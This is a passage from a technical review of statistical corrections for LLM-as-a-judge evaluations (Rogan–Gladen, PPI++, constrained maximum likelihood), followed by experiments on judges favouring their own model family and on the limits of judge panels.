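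An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the corrected share by about one point. That hardly matters if the share is 60%, but it is half the total if the share is 2%. A sample of 100 labelled harmless posts is too small to measure specificity that precisely, since three false alarms are compatible with a specificity anywhere from roughly 91% to 99%. The team would need about 5,000 labelled harmless posts to estimate the corrected share to within half a point. If people labelled 5,000 random posts and counted the harmful ones, they could estimate the share to within 0.4 points without using the judge.

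How the team divides its labels also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind as a pilot, then choosing m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1)√κ · m₁, where κ = (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) is the ratio of the two error rates. This gives a nearly even split in the 66% example and about 15 harmless posts for each harmful one in the harmful-post example. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges, and minimizing the variance formula directly gives a ratio closer to 38 for the harmful-post example. With either ratio, most of the labels should go to harmless posts, because they produce the false alarms.

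*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that language models recommended were in the catalogue. On the MovieLens film dataset, only three of the human labels were for items outside the catalogue, so the estimate of specificity depended only on those three. Three of the four corrected shares came out below zero.

The correction also fails when the judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. In one batch it reported no failures. With a specificity of 1, the formula is then zero divided by the sensitivity, so the result is zero however good or bad the judge is. *Catching One in Five* also warns that its sensitivity figure is for types of failure, while the formula needs the sensitivity for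 single turns of a conversation, because error rates have to refer to the same unit as the raw score.

The method works more as intended when the judge is better and the category is more common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points. In the calibration sample, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was 0.84. The researchers calculated an interval by resampling the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates to reflect the uncertainty from the small calibration sample and then applying the correction. But they had built the calibration sample around AI-written reviews, so they had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same when it compared two human reviewers.

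### Starting from the human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the other end. People label a random sample of the answers, and the judge grades both that sample and the rest. The share that people mark correct is already an unbiased estimate, so the judge is only needed to make it more precise. A refined version called PPI++ uses the formula

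θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂_cal).

Here Ȳ is the share of the labelled sample that people mark correct, p̂_cal is the judge's pass rate on that sample, p̂ is its pass rate on the remaining answers, and λ is a weight.

Suppose 60% of all answers are correct, but the 200 that people happen to label include only 110 correct ones, or 55%. The judge passes 99 of those 110 and 27 of the 90 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 63%. On the other 2,000 answers it passes 66%. The difference suggests that the labelled sample was a little worse than the rest, and λ determines how far to move the estimate in response:

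| λ | Estimator | Estimate from this sample | Usual 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Human labels alone | 55.0% | ±6.8 points |
| 0.58 | PPI++ | 56.7% | ±5.5 points |
| 1 | PPI | 58.0% | ±6.2 points |
| 1.67 | Rogan–Gladen | 60.0% | ±9.3 points |

The last row follows from a short derivation by Fiedler. When the error rates come from the same labelled sample, Rogan–Gladen is this formula with λ = 1/J. It gives exactly 60% here because the judge's error rates in the sample happen to match its true error rates. In most samples they don't, and multiplying by 1.67 amplifies the sampling error.

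PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance of its estimate. For this judge, 82% of the answers it passes are correct and 18% of the ones it fails are, a difference of 0.64. Multiplying that by the fraction of all answers that have no human label, 2,000/2,200, gives a λ of 0.58. If the judge's verdicts carried no information, λ would be zero and the PPI++ estimate would be the share of the labelled sample that humans marked correct, while Rogan–Gladen would divide by zero.

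*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. For yes-or-no labels on a random sample, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have in large samples. So does maximum likelihood, which picks the values of θ, q₀ and q₁ that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Plain PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is higher still unless the judge is perfect. For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, PPI++ does not always reach the lowest variance. A better method is to use the labelled sample to estimate the average human score for each judge score, without assuming that the two are related by a straight line.

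In simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, keeping 10% as the labelled sample and repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were poor at predicting the votes, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points wide, nearly the whole scale, while those from PPI++ and its equivalents averaged 27 to 30 points. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels in each sample would alone have given an interval of about 23 to 26 points, so it isn't clear that judges this weak reduced the human labelling needed.

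### Labels from a different set of answers

The case for PPI++ holds only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the team wants to measure. In the first worked example they were not, because the team used 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, while 60% of the answers in the test set were correct. The judge passes 60% of the labelled set, 10 points more than people do. Plain PPI would subtract those 10 points from the judge's 66% pass rate on the test set and report 56%, and PPI++ would report about 53%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure of 60%, because it uses the judge's separate pass rates for correct and wrong answers, which don't depend on the mix of answers in the labelled set.

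Lee and colleagues' main argument for the older method, Rogan–Gladen, is that it still works when the calibration sample is not random. They held the true share in the test set at 50% and varied it in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while all the alternatives they compared it with became biased. Chen, Lu and colleagues do not dispute this, and leave such shifts to future work. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Chen, Lu and colleagues were comparing how efficiently each method uses labels when the sample is random.

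Rogan–Gladen remains valid under this shift only if the judge's errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct. If the judge is also more likely to pass long answers, and the new answers are longer than the labelled ones, then q₀ and q₁ have changed and the correction is wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers and combining the results. This works only for influence quantities that someone has identified, and it leaves fewer labels for estimating each error rate.

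Both methods treat the human labels as true, so neither removes errors that people make.

### Sharing one calibration between models

Rogan–Gladen is attractive because a team might calibrate a judge once and then use it on every new model. Fiedler examined what happens when the judge's error rates differ between models. The two diagnostics are J for each model being graded and ΔJ, the difference in J between models.

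Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates divides the raw gap between them by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 65%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65 on A's answers but both 0.8 on B's. The raw scores are 53% and 59%. If A's error rates are used for both models, the 6-point gap is divided by 0.3, and B's estimated lead is 20 points when its true lead is 5.

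Fiedler's simulations all used a true gap of 5 points. In one series, ΔJ stayed at 0.05 while the judge got worse. The intervals from shared Rogan–Gladen contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate J, and did so less often as J fell. In the other series, J for model A stayed at 0.3 while ΔJ rose from zero. By the time ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. With separate labels for each model, the coverage of PPI++ intervals stayed close to 95% in the first series and fairly stable in the second. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided much of the bias, but their variance was often too high to make them competitive.

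The MMLU-Pro questions allow the same test on real models, because the answer key supplies the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions in each subject for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared version of Rogan–Gladen had labels only for Qwen 2.5, as though Qwen were a company's existing model and Gemma 3 a new candidate. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Gaps are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

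| | Mathematics | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J for Gemma 3 | 0.40 [0.30, 0.49] | 0.09 [−0.06, 0.25] |
| J for Qwen 2.5 | 0.52 [0.42, 0.61] | 0.38 [0.28, 0.49] |
| ΔJ | −0.12 [−0.25, 0.02] | −0.29 [−0.46, −0.13] |
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw gap | −4.6 [−7.8, −1.6] | −12.7 [−17.3, −7.9] |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 [−15.6, −3.0] | −33.0 [−49.3, −19.4] |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −3.7 [−17.6, 8.1] | −0.2 [−63.5, 52.8] |
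| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | −0.9 [−8.4, 5.9] | +14.9 [5.9, 23.7] |

In biology, the shared correction made the false gap in the raw scores more than twice as large. The judge had failed far more of Gemma's correct answers than of Qwen's, and with Qwen's error rates, the correction treats nearly all of those failed Gemma answers as truly wrong. Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias is

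[θ(q₁ − q₁′) − (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / J′,

where the primes mark the borrowed error rates. Putting in the biology figures gives about −46 points. The corrected accuracy for Gemma was 24%, against a true 77%, so the formula accounts for most of the error.

In biology, the interval for ΔJ is far from zero, which is a clear warning against sharing a calibration between the models. In mathematics the interval includes zero, but the shared correction still resulted in a confident lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same false leads in both subjects. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration, and recommends publishing q₀, q₁, J and ΔJ with their intervals.

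PPI++ got the direction right in biology, but its interval lies entirely above the true gap of 4.8 points. With J this low, it relies mostly on the labelled answers, and the calibration third may have contained questions that suited Gemma. The results from the two judges support this explanation, because PPI++ gave +14.9 with one and +13.7 with the other, although their verdicts differed. Doubling the number of labels by using the whole calibration third did not solve the problem.

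PPI++ still needs separate labels. Fiedler shows that if it uses labels from another model, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Any other method that infers the gap from raw scores and a shared calibration also has to divide by J. A team that reuses old labels must therefore assume that error rates carry over between models, and the biology results show how badly that assumption can fail.

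*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) reports a larger test. It compared 20 pairs of versions of AI agents that fix software bugs, typically an older model and its successor, on 250 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The reference label was whether the repaired program passed its tests. The judges, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received only the description of the bug and the proposed fix.

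Without correction, the judges' estimate of the difference between two versions was off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates from the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points. Part of that increase would occur even if the judge's error rates never changed, because dividing by J also enlarges the sampling error in the old labels. In about a quarter of the resamples, J fell to zero or below for at least one old version, so the correction could not be computed.

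But the error rates did change. For 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, Li detected error that came from the judge treating the two versions differently. Judges were also more likely to accept failed fixes from more capable agents. This held among agents attempting the same tasks and in a follow-up with a different agent framework. The natural explanation is that a strong agent's mistakes look more like correct work, though the data are observational and can't establish this. If that is right, correcting a newer, more capable model's scores with error rates measured on an older model will tend to make the newer one look better than it is.

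### Keeping the error rates within bounds

When there are very few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the truth, and this makes every estimate that uses them noisy. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose to limit how far they can stray. Their method, *constrained maximum likelihood*, has three steps:

1. Count how often each combination of human label and judge verdict occurs in the labelled sample, and use the counts to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates.
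2. Write down the probability of all the data, meaning the labelled sample and the much larger set that only the judge has graded, as a function of the true share and the two error rates.
3. Find the values that make this probability highest, while keeping each error rate inside its range.

They use 75% ranges. For a judge that passes 90 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones, this would keep the sensitivity between roughly 0.86 and 0.93, and the rate at which it passes wrong answers between roughly 0.25 and 0.36. The ranges widen with fewer labels.

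The limits reduce random error but can introduce bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case where the team fixes each error rate at a single value. If those values are wrong, the bias remains no matter how much data the team collects, while the reduction in random error shrinks, so ordinary maximum likelihood eventually becomes more accurate. They also find that when failures are rare, most of the bias comes from misjudging the false-alarm rate, as it did with the harmful posts.

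In experiments, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators, which is equivalent to making an interval less than 5% narrower. A version that groups the items by the judge's confidence, and estimates error rates separately for each group, cut the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels. One set of tests used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to estimate how often Alpaca-7B, an old chatbot, produced unsafe answers. The ranges come from the same labels that the likelihood uses. The theory doesn't cover this reuse, but it worked well in practice. The method does not help with the biology problem either, unless each model has its own labels.

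### How many labels a judge can save

Before any of these 2026 papers, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, had asked how much a judge can possibly help. They consider every method that combines human labels with a judge's verdicts and gives an unbiased result. Even with unlimited verdicts, the best such method makes each human label worth at most

τ = 1/(1 − ρ²)

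labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the judge in the 66% example, ρ² is 0.385 and τ is 1.63. Two hundred labels plus any number of verdicts are worth about 325 labels.

Their main theorem is that τ cannot exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it is grading. Suppose the graded model and the judge are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer, and all its errors are rejections of right answers. It then rejects 20% of the answers, the 10% that are wrong and another 10% that are right. Every answer it passes is right, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so τ is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8. If both were right 99% of the time, the same calculation would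 give 1.98.

New models are often better than any available judge, so a team testing whether its latest model is the best yet can save at most half of its human labels. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when the strongest models of the time graded much weaker ones.

A high rate of agreement does not remove the limit. If a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of answers, its raw score can be up to 15 points too high for one model and 15 too low for another, so it is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart. Dorner and colleagues also describe a case where the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those additional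 correct answers as wrong because they differ from its own, so the best model gets the lowest score.

The theorem covers only unbiased methods that use a single verdict per answer. Constrained maximum likelihood is slightly biased, so the limit does not strictly apply to it. A judge's stated confidence, or several judges' verdicts, can also give more information than a single yes or no, although Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of the limit for scores on a continuous scale.

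For comparing two versions of a system, Li finds that the savings are usually smaller still. Under simplifying assumptions, including a judge with the same error rates for both versions, the gain for the difference is

τ_D − 1 = (τ − 1)(1 − r)/(1 − r_ε),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' successes across tasks and r_ε is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so r is high, and most of what the judge gets right is common to both versions and cancels in the difference. If r is 0.6 and the judge's errors are unrelated, a 63% gain for a single score falls to 25% for the difference. In Li's data, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judges' verdicts made the interval for the difference only 5% narrower, which is about what nine more labelled tasks would have achieved.

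## Experiments on whether judges favour their own model family

A judge can make different errors on different systems. One suspected reason is that it is more lenient towards its own answers (*self-preference*), or towards answers from its own *family*, the models that one developer releases as a series (*family preference*). This is hard to test, because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be biased, or those answers may be better.

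An example in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why self-preference is hard to measure. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered the same questions, and then each compared the answers. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, compared with 50.0% from Llama and 54.5% from three unrelated models together. Qwen seems to favor its own answers slightly when Llama is the standard, but it slightly underrated them by the standard of the three unrelated models.

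More recent experiments are designed to work without a measure of each answer's true quality. Some give the same answers to different judges, while others use the same judge but replace its own answer with a comparable one from another model.

### The same answers, different judges

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families on every prompt, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge compared answers it had written.

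An answer scores 1 if the judge chooses it in both orders and 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order. Let P(j, c) be the average score that judge j gives to family c. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so each judge's four averages add up to 2.

The obvious way to look for bias is to take one judge and subtract its average score for the other three families from its score for its own. To see what this measures, write

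P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the general strength of family c and γ_jc is whatever is peculiar to that judge with that family. The b's sum to zero, and so do the γ's for each judge and for each family. For judge f, the average over the other three families is then 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3, and the difference is

(4/3)(b_f + γ_ff).

This statistic partly reflects the family's strength, so a judge from a strong family looks biased even if it is fair. In the data, the statistic correlated at 0.95 with the families' ability, estimated from their wins and losses.

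Awuni and colleagues instead stay with one candidate family and compare its own judge with the other three judges. The strength b_f is now in every term and cancels, which leaves (4/3)γ_ff. Here are both statistics, with scores as percentages:

| Family | Score from its own judge | Score from the other judges | Obvious statistic | Corrected lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
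| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The uncorrected statistic shows a strong bias in Qwen's judge toward its own family and none in Yi's, but the corrected statistic shows the two favoring their families equally. The average lift that judges give their own family is 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). It was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis that Awuni and colleagues tried, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

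The lift somewhat overstates how much each judge favors its own family. When Gemma's judge favors Gemma, the other families lose points in their comparisons with Gemma, which lowers the baseline for their own judges' lifts. If every judge gave its own family an extra δ points in each comparison, the lift would be (4/3)δ, so a lift of 6.7 points would mean a δ of 5. Even a judge that didn't favor its own family would show a positive lift if the other judges favored theirs. If γ reflects only favoritism, solving for the four judges gives a bias of about 7 points for Gemma, 6 each for Qwen and Yi, and only 1 for Llama.

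Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to self-preference in newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked, and then each model ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked that same answer. All eight judges leaned toward themselves, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. (With eight judges, only about an eighth of the average comes from the other judges promoting their own answers.)

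The largest effect was for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges also ranked them about second, so most of that high placement was deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of its rivals', which was still slightly higher than the other judges placed them. Raw scores can hide this bias because a judge that marks everyone strictly can still favour itself. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher.

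A regression can make the same comparison when the design is less tidy. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, estimates how strict each judge is and how often each model's responses fail, then checks whether judges treat their own family differently from what those estimates predict. It found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

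These designs show that sharing a model family with an answer changes a judge's verdict, but they don't show which judge is right. The Gemma judge might recognize real merits in Gemma's answers that the other judges miss. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their physician review. Awuni and colleagues did collect human labels, and two annotators agreed on 266 comparisons. Awuni's team could match 248 of these to verdicts from all four judges. On those 248, the coefficient for a family match rose from 0.370 to 0.382 when they controlled for the human verdict.

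Controlling for answer quality is a weaker check than it looks, because it could hardly have changed the coefficient. All four judges evaluate every answer, and exactly one of them is from the answer's own family, so better answers don't get a judge from their own family more often than worse ones. It would be more useful to use the human labels to test whether people tend to side with the family's own judge or with the others when they disagree.

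### Another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to earlier findings. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is right, so it may guess and vote for its own wrong answer about half the time. Studies that count such votes as self-preference will find a lot of it in weak judges.

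Their control, which they call the *evaluator quality baseline*, works as follows:

1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the correct one.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability again. If several models got it wrong, average over them.
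4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' about 43% of the time, a self-preference of 19.3 points.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, but their abstract and introduction give nearly opposite summaries of the results. According to the abstract, 51% of examples remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6% of the self-preference. According to the introduction, uncertain judging explains 89.6% of the self-preference. The full results support the introduction. Across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summarization, the control reduces the measured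 self-preference by an average of 89.6%. Of all 54 combinations, 28 (just under 52%) remain significant, so the 51% seems to be a share of combinations, not of single examples.

Averaging percentage reductions is also slightly odd, because a reduction can exceed 100% when a judge favours other models' wrong answers over its own. The average reduction over the same 50 combinations is 39% in relative terms, but about 5 percentage points in absolute terms.

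The control also reverses a finding about size. Chen, Wang and colleagues had measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's win rate for its own answers and the rate given by three other models. The gap was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, so they recommended larger judges. These are Roytburg and colleagues' results for the same series on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where "inferior" means that most of a panel of three other models preferred the competing answer:

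| Qwen2.5 model | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for other models' inferior answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model chose between answers almost at random, so it often picked its own answer when that answer was worse, which looks like very strong self-preference. The larger models made this mistake less often, but a larger share of their mistakes was specific to their own answers. A larger judge may still be the better choice because it picks the worse answer less often overall.

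Both answers are wrong, but a strong model's mistakes may be more persuasive than those of its substitutes, which could explain some of the excess in the larger models. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with substitutes that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and with substitutes of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones but noisier.

### How far the two results are compatible

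Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, while Roytburg and colleagues found that most measured self-preference disappears after a control. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Awuni and colleagues tested family preference in open-ended comparisons, whether or not the family's answer was good. Roytburg and colleagues tested self-preference only on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and many of those questions have a definite answer. Some preference remains in both experiments. On AlpacaEval, which supplied about a third of Awuni and colleagues' prompts, Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own inferior answers by 22.9 points after the control.

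Roytburg and colleagues' objection still applies to the crossed design in one respect. The corrected statistic fully removes a family's strength only if all judges are equally good at telling strong answers from weak ones. A judge that can't tell them apart gives every family about 50%. If that judge comes from a weak family, it scores its own family higher than the other judges do and so appears to favour it. Yi's figures fit this explanation, since its own judge gave it 49.7% and the others gave it 42.1%. An unusually discerning judge from a strong family will also score that family higher than other judges do, which could account for part of Qwen's lift.

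Poor discrimination alone wouldn't produce Gemma's result, since the other judges scored it below 50% and its own judge scored it above. Nor would it produce GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of three places. So at least some judges do favour their own family, but the crossed design cannot establish this for each family separately.

### Familiarity, style and labels

Judges may favor answers from their own model family because those answers are easier for them to predict. Awuni and colleagues calculated how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the answer's first 400 characters. Judges assigned a typical token a probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own family and 0.25 in other answers. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the coefficient for a family match by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

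This doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Two models with similar training may have learned the same phrasing and, separately, the same idea of a good answer. The judge would then find the text predictable but prefer it because of the shared idea, and the regression would still attribute the preference to predictability. Predictable text may also be better in some ways, such as being clearer. And in this kind of regression, adding a predictor can change a coefficient even if the new predictor explains none of the effect, so the 61% isn't a share of the preference. A proper test would vary how predictable the same answer is to a judge without changing its quality.

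When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the gap between Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts on its own answers and the panel's verdicts on them fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that style is one cause of the gap, although rewriting can also remove real differences between the answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200, thirty times over, and then all ten judged the resulting sets. The sets contained none of the models' own wording, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

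Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated its sets highly. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after controlling for each judge's severity and each model's quality. This estimate excluded two judges that used just two neighboring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points, but the effect was not significant in a statistical model that let it vary between judges.

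Self-preference disappeared when the wording was the same for everyone, as it should if judges respond to familiar wording. This was taken as evidence against familiarity because a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it, but familiar choices are different from familiar wording.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges whose selection they were looking at, sometimes falsely. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", whether or not the label was true. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

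Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing the name of the model behind every answer slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. One possible reason is that a model may not identify a name such as "claude-opus-5" as its own. Most of the bias in their experiment was present when no names were shown, so hiding authorship is worthwhile but does not remove the bias.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Each model judged pairs containing one of its own answers, which two other models had scored as practically equal to the alternative. Each pair was shown in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%. Self-preference was measured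 as this rate minus how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the pair. That baseline was 43.4% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The subtraction is meant to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it can't. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge sticks to its verdict, whatever its preferences. So a judge that prefers lists and writes them will still count as self-preferring. Other judges may prefer LongCat's answers just as much, and Yang and colleagues would have to test them on the same pairs to find out.

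They propose having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority. In four models with a strong bias toward themselves, this reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first didn't reliably help. Giving them a list of criteria made little difference in Ansari and colleagues' study, where the bias was 1.22 places with the list and 1.26 without it.

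### When the judge's relatives wrote the training data

A judge can also be related to a model from a different developer, because companies often train models on text that another model has written. If the judge is the model that wrote the text, or a relative of it, the new model may have learned habits that the judge scores highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

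In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three larger models, called teachers, judged these students against each other. The bias score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across both students' teachers, so the answers stay fixed while the judge changes. For two evenly matched students, a score of 20% means each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other's does.

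With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6%. With GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, perhaps because those two judges have similar tastes. Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting point:

| Relation between judge and data writer | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
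| Data writer itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method also mattered. When teachers only chose between pairs of answers for students to learn from, the score fell to 5.2%. When students saw a few of the teachers' answers as examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them, the score was slightly below zero. Mixing in other data weakened the effect roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

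The judges do not seem to recognize their students' answers. They did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them, while a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time. Style again seems to be part of the cause. In a separate test, having another model strip the style from the answers cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

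There is little evidence from real leaderboards. Li, Sun and colleagues looked at three sizes of Vicuna, an older chatbot related to GPT-4 through its training data. On average, these models ranked 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard that GPT-4 judged than on one based on human votes. Three sizes of one chatbot can't establish much, but few developers publish enough about their training data for a larger test. For the same reason, a team often can't tell whether its judge is related to the models being graded.

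### What this means for panels of judges

A common response to biased judges is to have several vote. This can reduce favouritism because judges from different families have different biases. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of one judge from each of the four families to panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism does not explain all of these differences, since judges also differ in other ways.

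Even a balanced panel cancels favouritism only if each judge favours its own family by the same amount. With the biases estimated above, Gemma would gain 7/4 points against Llama from its own judge and lose 1/4 of a point from Llama's, for a net advantage of 1.5 points. A candidate from a fifth family would have no judge from its own family. An advantage of this size matters in close rankings. In the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points, although AlpacaEval win rates are not quite the same quantity as the points above.

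Voting is much less effective against errors that the judges share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and also if they were individually more accurate. Some of this agreement is expected, since certain wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models tend to choose them. Still, choosing the most accurate judges from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent.

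Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge, from two vendors. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the decision models. Shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria and a reluctance to give top marks could all have contributed, but their effects could not be separated using the data.

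Kohli's finding that nine judges provide about two independent votes comes from a standard formula. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. On one dataset, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13 = 2.2. However many judges a team adds, the total can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, when independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best single judge beat the panel outright. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or with the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

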